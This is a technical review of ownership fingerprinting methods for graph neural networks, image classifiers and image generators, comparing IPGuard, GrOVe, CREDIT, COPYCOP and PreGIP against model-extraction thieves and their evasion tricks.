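# Ownership Fingerprints for Graph Neural Networks, GANs and Latent Diffusion Models

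## What an ownership fingerprint is and why decision boundaries are not enough

An ownership fingerprint is evidence that one machine-learning model was copied or derived from another. Owners want this evidence because models are expensive to train and fairly easy to steal. A thief can take the file of weights (the numbers set during training), or can send the model many queries and train a new model on the answers, which researchers call model extraction. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 190 works, assumes that owners cannot reliably prevent either kind of theft. Owners therefore need a way to recognise a stolen model when it turns up behind somebody else's service.

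An ownership dispute involves a target model, which belongs to the owner, and a suspect model, whose origin is in question. (Some papers write "source" or "victim" for the target.) If the suspect derives from the target, by copying and altering it or by extraction, it is a surrogate. If its maker trained it without using the target, it is an independent model, and calling it stolen would be a false accusation. The verifier, either the owner or a trusted third party, decides which it is. Many methods use a small classifier to help with this decision. The owner trains it on shadow models, which are surrogates and independent models that the owner makes for this purpose.

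An independent model may share its training data with the target. Two companies can train the same architecture on the same public dataset and end up with different weights, because training starts from random weights. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) holds that the fingerprint of one such model should not match the other. This rule concerns model ownership, which is separate from dataset ownership. According to *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024), a model that someone trains from scratch on the owner's data counts as stolen under dataset ownership but not under model ownership.

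The choice of independent models affects how hard an experiment is. Waheed and colleagues train theirs on the target's own data, the case most likely to produce a false accusation. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent model as one trained on unrelated data, which makes the test easier. A fingerprint that has passed only the easier test might be responding mainly to the training data rather than to the model.

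### Two meanings of "fingerprint"

Sun and colleagues use "fingerprint" for something the owner finds in a finished model without changing it, and "watermark" for anything the owner puts in on purpose.

Others use "fingerprint" to mean nearly the opposite. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) write a different string of bits into each customer's copy of an image generator, and a decoder network reads the string from any picture the copy makes. They call the string a fingerprint because it shows which customer's copy leaked, and they use "watermark" for a single mark that all copies share. By the survey's definition, both marks are watermarks.

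The terminology has long been inconsistent, and nobody has settled it. Sun and colleagues noted that surveys classify the same papers differently because their definitions differ. Work on language models is also inconsistent. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "fingerprint" for both kinds and distinguishes "intrinsic" from "invasive" fingerprints. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) calls the name misleading for embedded signals and classifies them as watermarks, while *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (November 2026) treats "invasive fingerprinting" and "model watermarking" as synonyms.

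The clearest labels are "intrinsic fingerprint" for a feature of an unmodified model's behaviour and "embedded identifier" for a bit string written into a copy. In practice, they differ mostly in timing. An owner has to embed an identifier before release, which can reduce the model's quality. Cao and colleagues cite a 0.5% loss of accuracy from putting 20 watermark examples into a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. An intrinsic fingerprint doesn't reduce accuracy, and the owner can extract one from a model that is years old.

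### A fingerprint at the decision boundary

The best-known intrinsic fingerprints come from image classifiers. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where two labels tie for the highest score. Independently trained classifiers mostly agree on clear photographs, but their exact decision boundaries differ.

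A toy case shows how an owner can use this. Let the inputs be pairs of numbers (x, y) and the labels A and B. The target outputs B when x + y exceeds 10. A thief copies it and trains the copy a little further (fine-tuning), which shifts the boundary to 10.2. Somebody else trains an independent model on the same data and ends up with a slightly tilted line. On easy inputs such as (1, 2) or (9, 9) all three models agree, so agreement there is worthless as evidence. The owner therefore picks four inputs that lie half a unit from the target's boundary:

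| Input | Target: B if x + y > 10 | Fine-tuned copy: B if x + y > 10.2 | Independent: B if 1.2x + 0.8y > 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8.5) | B | B | A |
| (8, 2.5) | B | B | B |
| (2, 7.5) | A | A | A |
| (8, 1.5) | A | A | B |

The copy gives the target's label on all four inputs, and the independent model does so on two. Cao and colleagues call the share of inputs on which the labels agree the matching rate, and their verifier declares the suspect stolen when this rate reaches a threshold.

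The result depends heavily on how far the inputs lie from the boundary. With the same x values but a distance of only 0.1, the copy's shifted boundary flips the labels of both B inputs, so the copy matches on only two of the four, no better than the independent model. At a distance of 4, the independent model matches on all four, and its maker faces a false accusation.

IPGuard, the method of Cao and colleagues, does this for real images. It draws two labels i and j at random, starts from some image, and changes the pixels by gradient descent (small steps in whichever direction lowers a chosen quantity) so as to minimise

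$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)),$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the logit of label i and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The left term vanishes once label j leads label i by k, and the right term vanishes once no other label beats i. The search stops there, so k plays the part of the distance in the toy case. The fingerprint consists of 100 such images with the target's labels, and going up to 10,000 images made almost no difference.

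Cao and colleagues chose k by experiment. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) instead derive lower and upper limits for the distance. The lower limit depends on how much a thief's alterations can shift the logits, and the upper limit on how strongly independent models predict the original label. When the lower limit exceeds the upper, they discard the candidate image. They can only estimate the limits, using a finite pool of shadow models, so the guarantee depends on the quality of that pool.

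Experimenters test fingerprints on suspect models whose origin they know. The false positive rate is the share of independent models wrongly called stolen, and the false negative rate is the share of surrogates missed. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. The AUC is a common summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen surrogate scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen independent model, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cao and colleagues point out that the AUC is 1 whenever every surrogate outranks every independent model, however small the gap, and a small gap gives little assurance about models that weren't tested. They propose another measure, ARUC, which takes the area under the curves for surrogates caught and independent models cleared as the threshold varies, and is therefore higher when the gap is wide.

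The IPGuard paper describes a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 15 surrogates and 80 other models, 50 of which had the target's architecture. It reports that IPGuard recognised the surrogates and cleared the rest. But every surrogate was an altered copy of the target, made by fine-tuning, partly retraining or pruning it (removing its least important weights), and none came from model extraction.

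Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, tested IPGuard on surrogates trained from scratch on the target's labels, and its AUC was only 0.63. The surrogates gave the fingerprint label 17.61% of the time, and independent models gave it 16.29% of the time. A boundary relearned from examples apparently does not follow the original closely enough to give the same labels to points so near it.

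Their own method looks for inputs that do carry over. It builds on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Many of these fool any model trained for the same task, which makes them useless as evidence. Some, Lukas and colleagues argued, should fool only the target and its surrogates, since a surrogate learns the target's answers, mistakes included, while an independent model learns the true labels. They call such examples conferrable, and score an input x with wrong label t by

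$$\mathrm{Confer}(x; t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(S, x; t)\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{Transfer}(R, x; t)\bigr),$$

where Transfer is the share of a group of models that outputs t, S is a group of surrogates and R a group of independent models. The owner trains 18 of each, searches for inputs with a high score, and keeps those that score at least 0.95. That is stricter than it looks. With 18 models a side, a single dissenter brings the score down to 17/18, or about 0.944, so in effect the vote has to be unanimous.

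The AUC on retrained surrogates rose from 0.63 to 1.0, but the separation was less clean than that suggests. With the smallest image changes tested, unseen surrogates gave the fingerprint label 85% of the time and unseen independent models 42%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Independent models matched so often partly because wrong labels tend to be natural ones. For example, a model that misclassifies a cat will usually label it a dog. A thief can also evade the method with adversarial training, which means training the stolen model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. This cut the match rate to 15%, far below the 75% threshold for that setting, and the stolen model was as accurate as the target (89.75% against 89.30%).

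### Graph networks: a boundary that is hard to search

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations or accounts joined by friendships. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node, the node embedding, from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. It works in layers, and each layer passes messages along the edges:

$$h_v^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}\bigl(h_v^{l-1},\ \mathrm{MSG}(h_v^{l-1}, h_u^{l-1} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v))\bigr).$$

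Here $h_v^l$ is the embedding of node v after layer l, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of v's neighbours, MSG gathers their vectors and AGG combines the result with the node's own vector. At layer 0 the embedding is the node's features. GraphSAGE, a common architecture, appends the mean of the neighbours' vectors to the node's own. If node v has the feature 2 and its neighbours have 4 and 6, after one layer v has the embedding (2, 5), ignoring the learned weights. After two layers v also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

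The same small graph shows why the IPGuard search does not carry over directly. Cutting the edge to the neighbour with feature 6 moves v from (2, 5) to (2, 4). An edge cannot be partly cut, so gradient descent has no small step to take. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) raised this difficulty early, and added that it is unclear what an unnoticeable change to a graph would be. The cut also alters the other node, which has lost a neighbour. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the samples are not independent, so changing one node shifts the predictions for others. Waheed and colleagues use these points to argue that fingerprints designed for images do not transfer easily. They extend the argument to dataset inference, a data-ownership test that adds noise to the owner's training examples to see how far they lie from the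 suspect's boundary. It is unclear what adding noise to one node means when the nodes are linked.

Boundary fingerprints are still possible on graphs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, found the discreteness of graphs easy to handle with integrated gradients, a technique that adds up the gradient along a path from "no edge" to "edge". Graph networks are often classifiers that sort papers by subject or customers by risk, so they have labels and a decision boundary. Shen and colleagues avoid the search by picking existing nodes near the boundary.

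Decision boundaries are a harder obstacle when a service returns embeddings instead of labels. *COPYCOP* (Nandakumar and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes Embeddings-as-a-Service, in which customers send a graph, receive node embeddings and use them for their own tasks. Shen and colleagues say that owners expose labels or embeddings depending on the interface. An embedding is a vector of real numbers, so a verifier who receives only embeddings has no labels to flip or to match between models. GrOVe, the method of Waheed and colleagues, therefore compares the embeddings themselves.

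To compare embeddings, the verifier needs embedding access, which means seeing the suspect model's node embeddings. With output-only access, the verifier sees only final outputs such as class probabilities or labels. Papers use different names for these settings. Waheed and colleagues call a setting black-box when outsiders can see the embeddings but not the architecture. *Black-Box Verification for GNN Ownership Via Decision Boundary Fingerprints* treats node embeddings as internal to the model, calls GrOVe "gray-box", and reserves "black-box" for a verifier who sees only class probabilities. A method described as black-box may therefore still need embeddings, in which case it cannot test a stolen model whose service returns only labels. In *Revisiting Black-box Ownership Verification for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) concluded from their experiments that existing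 methods either require unrealistic conditions or lose accuracy in the most practical settings.

### Image generators: no boundary at all

Image generators pose a more basic problem because they do not classify anything. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two competing networks. The generator turns random numbers, or in some designs an input picture, into an image. The discriminator, the only part with a decision boundary, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator gets wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Fingerprinting Generative Adversarial Networks* that only the generator remains in use after training.

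A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, noise gradually drowns a clean image $x_0$, and the version at step t is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as t grows. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually with a text prompt to steer it. A latent diffusion model runs this process on a small compressed representation, the latent, because working on full-size images is slow. A separate network, the latent decoder, then turns the finished latent into a picture.

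An owner can still look for odd inputs to a generator, but Li and colleagues found two drawbacks in using the output image as a fingerprint. Images are more sensitive than labels to changes in the model or the input, so a thief can erase the evidence with slight alterations. They are also easier to notice. "Dog" is an ordinary answer from a classifier even when it is wrong, whereas a bizarre picture shows the thief that somebody is testing the service. Matching images is also harder than checking whether two labels are the same, because a fine-tuned copy will almost never reproduce an image pixel for pixel. The verifier therefore needs a measure of similarity and a cut-off before counting matches.

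According to *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* (2026), boundary methods are hard to extend to diffusion models because these models are random. They map distributions of noise to images, whereas a classifier maps each input to one output. The randomness depends partly on the choice of sampler. In *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use deterministic sampling, which turns each starting noise into exactly one image. That image still has no label.

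Chen and colleagues object that earlier fingerprints for diffusion models need control over the intermediate denoising steps, which a public service does not offer. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates white-box verification, where the verifier holds the suspect's files and can steer the generation, from black-box verification, where the verifier submits prompts and sees finished images. Both terms describe access to the suspect model, and the owner always has full access to the target.

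The usual score for embedded identifiers is bit accuracy, the share of bits in the extracted string that match a given customer's string. An unrelated image should match about half the bits by chance, and the verifier attributes an image to a customer when the score passes a threshold. Fei and colleagues compute their false positive rate over images, so a rate of 1% means that one in a hundred unrelated images is wrongly attributed to a customer. Waheed and colleagues compute theirs over models, so the same rate means that one in a hundred models that were not stolen is wrongly called stolen.

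## Identifying a graph network from its node embeddings

The case for embeddings as evidence starts from how thieves copy them. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes an extraction attack on services that return embeddings. (An inductive network trains on one graph and then runs on graphs it has never seen.) The thief sends in a graph of n nodes, gets back the target's embedding $h_t(v)$ for every node v, and trains another graph network to minimise

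$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_v \lVert h_s(v) - h_t(v)\rVert,$$

which is the average distance between the surrogate's embeddings and the target's. A small classifier on top then learns to turn the copied embeddings into labels. In the Type I version of the attack, the thief knows which nodes of the query graph share an edge. In Type II the thief has only the node features, and guesses the edges by linking nodes with similar features and then refining the guess. In one test on PubMed, a citation network, a Type I surrogate labelled 87.7% of nodes correctly and agreed with the target on 90.6%. Researchers call this agreement fidelity.

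A surrogate is trained only to reproduce the target's embeddings. Nothing in an independent model's training pushes it toward those embeddings, even if it uses the same data. The hidden units of a network have no natural order, so swapping two coordinates of every embedding, along with the matching weights in the next layer, leaves every prediction unchanged. Training from random weights arrives at one of a great many equivalent arrangements, and an extraction attack copies the target's particular one.

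Waheed (2023), in *On Using Embeddings for Ownership Verification of Graph Neural Networks*, hypothesized that embeddings could serve as fingerprints. Waheed and colleagues tested this with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors as points in two dimensions and keeps near neighbours together. They trained 54 pairs of networks on the same data and 54 pairs on different data. In every case the two networks' embeddings formed visibly separate clouds, even when the networks shared both data and architecture. They then compared 108 combinations of a target, a surrogate and an independent model. The surrogate's cloud overlapped the target's, while the independent model's cloud was separate.

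They concluded that embeddings can settle model ownership but probably not dataset ownership, because two networks trained on the same data look no more alike than two networks trained on different data. They based the second conclusion on visual inspection of plots. Two networks could learn the same grouping of papers in different coordinates, and a plot of the raw coordinates would still show two separate clusters, so a subtler comparison might find a trace of the shared data. Either way, the result is good for an owner who wants to avoid false accusations.

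Some outside support for the idea comes from Zhou and colleagues, who drew the same kind of map for models trained on CiteSeer, another citation network. The embeddings of a surrogate and an independent model separated cleanly, but their class probabilities overlapped. When Zhou and colleagues ran GrOVe on the probabilities, it did little better than guessing in most settings.

### How GrOVe decides

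Waheed and colleagues could not reliably identify stolen models by measuring the distance between the target's and the suspect's embeddings of each node. The distances were generally smaller for surrogates than for independent models, but the two distributions overlapped so much that no cut-off gave acceptable error rates.

GrOVe therefore keeps the squared difference in each coordinate and trains a classifier to learn which patterns distinguish surrogates from independent models. For example, suppose the target embeds a node as (1, 4, 2), a surrogate embeds it as (1, 4, 5) and an independent model embeds it as (3, 6, 3). Both models' embeddings are at distance 3 from the target's, but the squared differences are (0, 0, 9) for the surrogate and (4, 4, 1) for the independent model. If surrogates tend to differ from the target in one coordinate and independent models in all of them, a classifier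 can learn to tell them apart even when the total distance is the same.

In the first of two phases, the verifier trains a classifier. It builds shadow models for the target, some of them surrogates made by running the extraction attack and the rest independent models. It feeds a verification graph to all of them and computes, for every node, the vector of squared differences between each model's embedding and the target's. It labels the vectors from surrogates "similar" and those from independent models "not similar". Comparing one shadow model with the target yields a training example for every node in the graph, so a few shadow models are enough. The classifier is a small two-layer network.

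To judge a suspect, the verifier feeds the verification graph to the suspect and the target, computes the same vectors, and runs the classifier on each node. If the classifier labels more than 50% of the nodes similar, the verifier concludes that the suspect is a surrogate. On ACM, the smallest dataset in the tests, the verification graph has 303 nodes, so 152 similar nodes are enough. The exact threshold did not matter much, because the classifier labels about 90% of nodes similar for a surrogate and about 10% for an independent model.

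Waheed and colleagues used six datasets: three citation networks, two networks that link authors or papers through shared authorship, and a network of products that customers buy together. They tested GraphSAGE, GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) and GIN (which adds up the neighbours' vectors). They split each dataset into 40% for training the target, 40% for the thief's queries, 10% for measuring accuracy and 10% for verification. Two choices made the tests demanding. The thief's data never overlapped with the target's, which makes the surrogate less similar to the target, and the independent models trained on the target's own 40%, which makes them more similar to it.

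In GrOVe's evaluation, three independent and two surrogate shadow models were trained for each target, then nine fresh versions of each were tested, 45 models in all. The whole experiment was repeated five times. GrOVe missed no surrogates on any dataset, including Type II surrogates, which the classifier had never seen in training. The false positive rate was zero on three datasets, 0.2% on PubMed, 2.2% on ACM and 3.4% on the Amazon product network. With 27 independent test models per target, 3.4% is about one false accusation per target.

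They also attacked the fingerprint in several ways:

| Attempt to remove the fingerprint | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole surrogate on new data | No surrogates missed; the surrogate's accuracy often rose slightly |
| Extracting a second model from the surrogate | No surrogates missed; accuracy fell by about 8 points on Amazon and 12 on CiteSeer, but by almost nothing on the co-authorship network |
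| Training the surrogate to give its embeddings a different distribution | The attack failed to change the distribution, and GrOVe caught every surrogate |
| Pruning | GrOVe began to miss surrogates once 20–30% of weights were gone, on five of six datasets |

GrOVe failed against pruning, which matters because a thief could remove up to about 40% of the weights before accuracy dropped by more than five points. Waheed and colleagues fixed this by adding pruned surrogates to the classifier's training data, after which GrOVe missed almost no surrogates at up to 40% pruning. The false positive rate fell to 1.4% on Amazon and to zero on ACM, but rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on PubMed. The fix worked because the verifier knew which alteration to train for. The row about changing the distribution is weaker evidence than the others because it covers only one failed attempt.

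The drawback is computing time. For each target, the verifier trains six independent models and two surrogates, adds pruned versions of the surrogates to make ten models in all, and then trains the classifier. This took between 48 minutes and three hours in the reported experiments, or eight to twelve times as long as training the target. That seems tolerable for networks of this size, since the verifier does it only in a dispute, but it would be much less so for a target that took weeks to train.

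### What GrOVe takes for granted

GrOVe needs access to embeddings. Waheed and colleagues say the method still applies when the target's service returns only labels, as long as the verifier can look inside the target.

The classifier also needs the two embeddings to have the same number of coordinates, because its input is the difference between them. Every network in the experiments had hidden layers of 256 units, so mismatched sizes were not tested. If a thief trained a surrogate whose embeddings had 128 or 512 coordinates, the classifier would have no input.

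GrOVe's most serious assumption is that nobody has transformed the suspect's outputs. Suppose a thief rotates every embedding by the same angle before returning it. This preserves the distances between nodes, so customers can group nodes or train classifiers on the embeddings as well as before. But it changes the coordinates, which are what GrOVe compares. Waheed and colleagues address this through GrOVe's registration protocol, in which the accused hands over the model and the verifier inspects it for unusual layers that alter the output. This is sensible where a court or regulator can compel the accused to cooperate, but it makes protection against transformed outputs depend on having the suspect's file. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues class GrOVe as a white-box method, although its inventors call it black-box.

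GrOVe also assumes that the surrogate imitates the target closely. Waheed and colleagues concede that it might miss an extraction attack that aims for good accuracy without high fidelity, though they knew of no such attack on graph networks. Zhou and colleagues noted that in GrOVe's published tests, the verifier's shadow surrogates used the same query data as the thief, had the same number of layers as the thief's model, and covered its architecture. A real verifier would have to guess all three. In a later test by *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), GrOVe caught only 74% of extracted surrogates, with a false positive rate of 0.4%.

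One way around the problem of transformed coordinates is to compare a quantity that does not depend on them. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one model's embedding narrows down the other's. An invertible transformation such as a rotation leaves the true mutual information unchanged, and the two embeddings can differ in length. The owner adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every embedding the service returns. The noise puts a ceiling on the mutual information that any other model can share with the released embeddings,

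$$\beta_{\max} = \frac{n\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where n is the number of inputs and $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the embeddings of two neighbouring inputs. The verifier estimates the mutual information between suspect and target, and declares the suspect stolen if it exceeds a threshold somewhat below the ceiling.

CREDIT bounds both kinds of error, and the bounds shrink exponentially as the verification set grows. But the bound on missed surrogates also depends on how far the surrogate's true mutual information lies above the threshold, so it is weak for surrogates close to the threshold. CREDIT's AUC was 1.0 for four kinds of image classifier, but *GraphIP-Bench* measured 0.778 and 0.750 on two protein graph datasets. The independent models in CREDIT's own tests came from entirely different training set-ups, which makes them easier to recognise as independent than those in GrOVe's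 tests. The owner adds noise to the outputs, so this isn't an intrinsic fingerprint either, and the noise can reduce accuracy. A GraphSAGE model on one of the protein datasets dropped from 50.8% to 46.9%, although a few models on the other dataset improved slightly.

### COPYCOP: where the embedding stops changing

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti looked for a property of the unmodified target that a thief cannot remove by transforming the outputs. They chose stationary points, the inputs at which small changes barely affect the embedding.

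Take a network with a single node, a single feature x and an embedding of two numbers. The target computes h(x) = (1 + x², 2 − x²). Its derivative is (2x, −2x), which is zero at x = 0, so 0 is a stationary point. A thief copies the target, rotates every embedding by 90 degrees and multiplies it by 5, giving (5x² − 10, 5x² + 5). The derivative is now (10x, 10x), which is also zero at x = 0. An independently trained network computes (1 + x, 2 − x²). Its derivative is (1, −2x), which is (1, 0) at x = 0, so 0 is not a stationary point of that network.

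At x = 0 the target and the independent model both have the embedding (1, 2), while the thief's is (−10, 5). A verifier who compared distances at this point would accuse the innocent party and clear the thief. Checking whether each embedding moves when x changes slightly gives the right answer. The table shows how far each embedding moves, as a fraction of its length, when x increases by 0.1 from the stationary point, x = 0, and from an arbitrary point, x = 1.

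| Model | Relative change from x = 0 | Relative change from x = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.006 | 0.133 | 0.05 |
| Rotated and scaled copy | 0.006 | 0.133 | 0.05 |
| Independent model | 0.045 | 0.104 | 0.43 |

COPYCOP computes this ratio for real networks. A test point t consists of a graph with features X, one of its nodes i, and a direction w in which to nudge that node's features. For any network F, the relative change is

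$$q_F(t) = \frac{\lVert h_i(X + \delta w) - h_i(X)\rVert}{\lVert h_i(X)\rVert},$$

where $X + \delta w$ means that node i's features have moved a small distance δ along w and nothing else has changed. The score is

$$\beta_F = \frac{\text{average of } q_F \text{ over the target's stationary points}}{\text{average of } q_F \text{ over random points}}.$$

If $\beta$ for the suspect falls below a threshold, the method classifies the suspect as a surrogate. Rotating an embedding, multiplying it by a constant or padding it with zeros changes neither average, so the score stays the same.

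To find stationary points, the owner starts from a realistic graph and adjusts the node features to minimise the embedding's response to the nudge, plus a penalty for moving away from the original features. The search changes only the features, which avoids the problem that an edge cannot be partly cut, and it doesn't use gradients. Where features must be whole numbers, the nudge is one unit of one feature, which is not small, so the theory no longer strictly applies.

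The theory says that the score separates the two kinds of suspect under certain conditions. Some of them concern the thief. The surrogate's embeddings, before any transformation, must lie within a small distance ε of the target's, with ε much smaller than the nudge δ. The transformation must not stretch or squash distances too unevenly: for some positive constants c and C, it may multiply the distance between two embeddings by no less than c and no more than C. It must also leave the zero vector at zero. Under these conditions, the surrogate's score is at most of the order of

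$$\left(\frac{C}{c}\right)^2 \max\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta},\ \delta\right).$$

A rotation has C = c, so the first factor is 1. If the thief multiplies the coordinates by different factors between 1 and 10, C/c can reach 10, which makes the bound 100 times looser. The bound is also useless for a surrogate that imitates the target only roughly, so COPYCOP's guarantee relies on high fidelity, as GrOVe does.

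The protection against false accusations depends on the other two assumptions, which are about independent models. The first is that at least a share γ of the target's stationary points are not stationary for any independent model. The second is that an independent model responds to a nudge at those points as strongly, on average, as it does at random points. A share γ of the points therefore contributes a normal response and the rest contribute almost nothing, so an independent model's score is at least about γ. By the theorem, COPYCOP reaches the correct verdict with high probability when the threshold is γ/2 and there are enough sample points.

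Nobody knows γ in advance, so Nandakumar and Chakrabarti suggest that the owner train several independent networks on the target's data, compute their scores and set the threshold from those scores. The threshold is therefore an estimate from a finite sample of models, much as it is in the boundary methods.

The experiments support the assumptions about independent models in typical cases, but a false accusation would come from an unusual model with a low score. The assumptions could fail if networks trained on the same data learn to ignore the same useless features. If some word never helps to classify a paper, every competent network could be nearly flat in that direction, and the target's stationary points would then be stationary for independent models too. The supporting evidence comes from a variant of the score that the experiments use to avoid unstable division. For each stationary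 point, it ranks the suspect model's response among its responses at random points, from 0 to 100, and then averages the ranks. If an independent model responds to the target's stationary points as it does to random points, the average should be about 50, which it was for most datasets and architectures.

The theorem's proof also assumes that embeddings are twice differentiable, at least around the points the verifier uses, but all five architectures tested use ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero. Support for the method therefore has to come mostly from the experiments.

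### How well COPYCOP works

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested 14 datasets, which cover molecules, citations, purchases, social networks and finance. Their architectures were GIN, GraphSAGE and three others: GCN, which averages over neighbours, ARMA, which uses a more elaborate filter, and MixHop, which mixes neighbours at several distances. Each model took a turn as the target while the others served as independent models, and the thief used extraction. For comparison they ran a watermark called PreGIP. These are the average AUCs:

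| Method | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | ARMA | MixHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPYCOP | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| PreGIP | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

COPYCOP had a perfect AUC in 73% of the 70 combinations of dataset and architecture, including every dataset for GCN. The averages include some poor results. For GraphSAGE, the AUC was 0.64 on a dataset of molecules screened against HIV and on the DBLP citation network. On an Amazon dataset, it was 0.64 for GIN and 0.67 for ARMA. For ARMA, it was perfect on only five of the 14 datasets. The whole-number features don't seem to explain the poor results, because the HIV dataset has them but so do two others on which COPYCOP was perfect or nearly perfect.

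The AUCs below 1, such as 0.64, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.93, are spaced in steps of about 1/14 or 1/18. This suggests that each AUC comes from fairly few comparisons between models, so a perfect AUC on one dataset is weaker evidence than it looks. The consistency across 14 datasets is more persuasive than any single result.

*PreGIP* (Dai, Lin and Wang, 2024) watermarks networks that an owner pretrains and shares with others, who build their own classifiers on top. The owner generates pairs of random graphs with different sizes and edge densities. During training, an extra loss term pulls the two embeddings of each pair together and pushes both away from the embeddings of real graphs. A classifier built on a stolen copy will then tend to give both graphs in a pair the same label, and the owner uses the share of matching pairs as evidence of copying. To protect the watermark against fine-tuning, the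 training also keeps each pair's embeddings close under the small weight change that would separate them most.

Dai and colleagues designed PreGIP to catch a thief who copies the network and fine-tunes it, but the thief in the COPYCOP experiments used extraction. Such a thief queries the target with ordinary graphs, which almost certainly don't include the owner's random ones, so the surrogate has no occasion to learn the target's odd behaviour on them. PreGIP's AUC for GIN was 0.00 on three datasets, meaning that every independent model looked more suspicious than every surrogate. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti also scored PreGIP by the distance between paired embeddings, because their setting has no labels to compare, and they reported the better of the two scores they tried. The result is good evidence that a watermark on special inputs struggles against extraction, but the experiments didn't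 test PreGIP against the copying and fine-tuning it was built to detect.

The comparison with GrOVe used 20 transformations of the surrogate's embeddings. For each pair of a surrogate and an independent model, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti checked which one each method rated more suspicious before and after the transformation, and reported how often the ranking changed. COPYCOP's ranking never changed under reordering, rotation, uniform scaling or projection into more dimensions, as expected from the theory. GrOVe's ranking changed in up to 48% of cases when the thief rotated the embeddings and multiplied them by 5, and in up to 53% when the thief mixed the coordinates with a random matrix and then scaled each one differently.

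On average GrOVe looks far worse, but much of the gap comes from the way of counting. Three of the 20 transformations change the number of coordinates, so GrOVe cannot run at all, and each counts as 100% error. It is fair to penalise GrOVe for this, because changing the dimension is an easy trick. Still, averaging the published percentages over the other 17 transformations gives a different picture:

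| Share of answers that changed | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | ARMA | MixHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPYCOP, all 20 | 4% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 6% |
| GrOVe, all 20 | 15% | 22% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| COPYCOP, the 17 that GrOVe can handle | 5% | 2% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| GrOVe, the same 17 | 1% | 8% | 12% | 13% | 2% |

On these 17, GrOVe is more stable for GCN and MixHop, COPYCOP is more stable for GIN and GraphSAGE, and they are about equal for ARMA. A verifier that ranks a pair wrongly both before and after the transformation gets a perfect score on this measure, so stability doesn't show accuracy. This may partly explain why GrOVe's results never changed when the thief added a constant to every coordinate, which is surprising for a method that subtracts coordinates. The paper gives no AUC for GrOVe, so it doesn't show which method is more accurate on undisguised surrogates.

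COPYCOP is weakest mostly where the theory predicts. Replacing each coordinate by its exponential stretches some distances far more than others, so C/c becomes very large. This changed 9% of answers for GIN, 20% for GraphSAGE and 40% for ARMA. Adding a constant to each coordinate breaks the rule that the zero vector must stay at zero. It alters the length of the embedding, which is the denominator of q, and changed up to 26% of answers. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti describe the method as working under such shifts, which is true for GIN (2–3%) but overstated for ARMA. A verifier could perhaps avoid the problem with shifts by not dividing by length, but would then need another way to handle scaling.

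COPYCOP did better against ordinary alterations. Its AUC stayed stable throughout fine-tuning, and it held steady under pruning until the thief had removed about 40% of the surrogate's weights, or 70% for GIN. These results are averaged over five datasets and measured relative to the AUC before the alteration, so they show only that detection got no worse. A case that started at an AUC of 0.64 would stay at about 0.64.

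A thief could also add random noise to the embeddings. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti argue that noise makes the embeddings less useful, and that the thief doesn't know how much is needed to get past the threshold. The toy network suggests that a modest amount may be enough, because COPYCOP relies on detecting a very small change. At x = 0, the target's embedding moves by only 0.014. If the thief's noise alters the difference between two answers by about 0.1, less than 5% of the embedding's length, the ratio for the stolen copy rises from 0.05 to about 0.3, most of the way to the independent model's 0.43. The verifier could average the noise away by repeating queries, unless the thief always returns the same noise for the same input. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti did not test noise on the outputs directly, and offer pruning and fine-tuning as substitutes.

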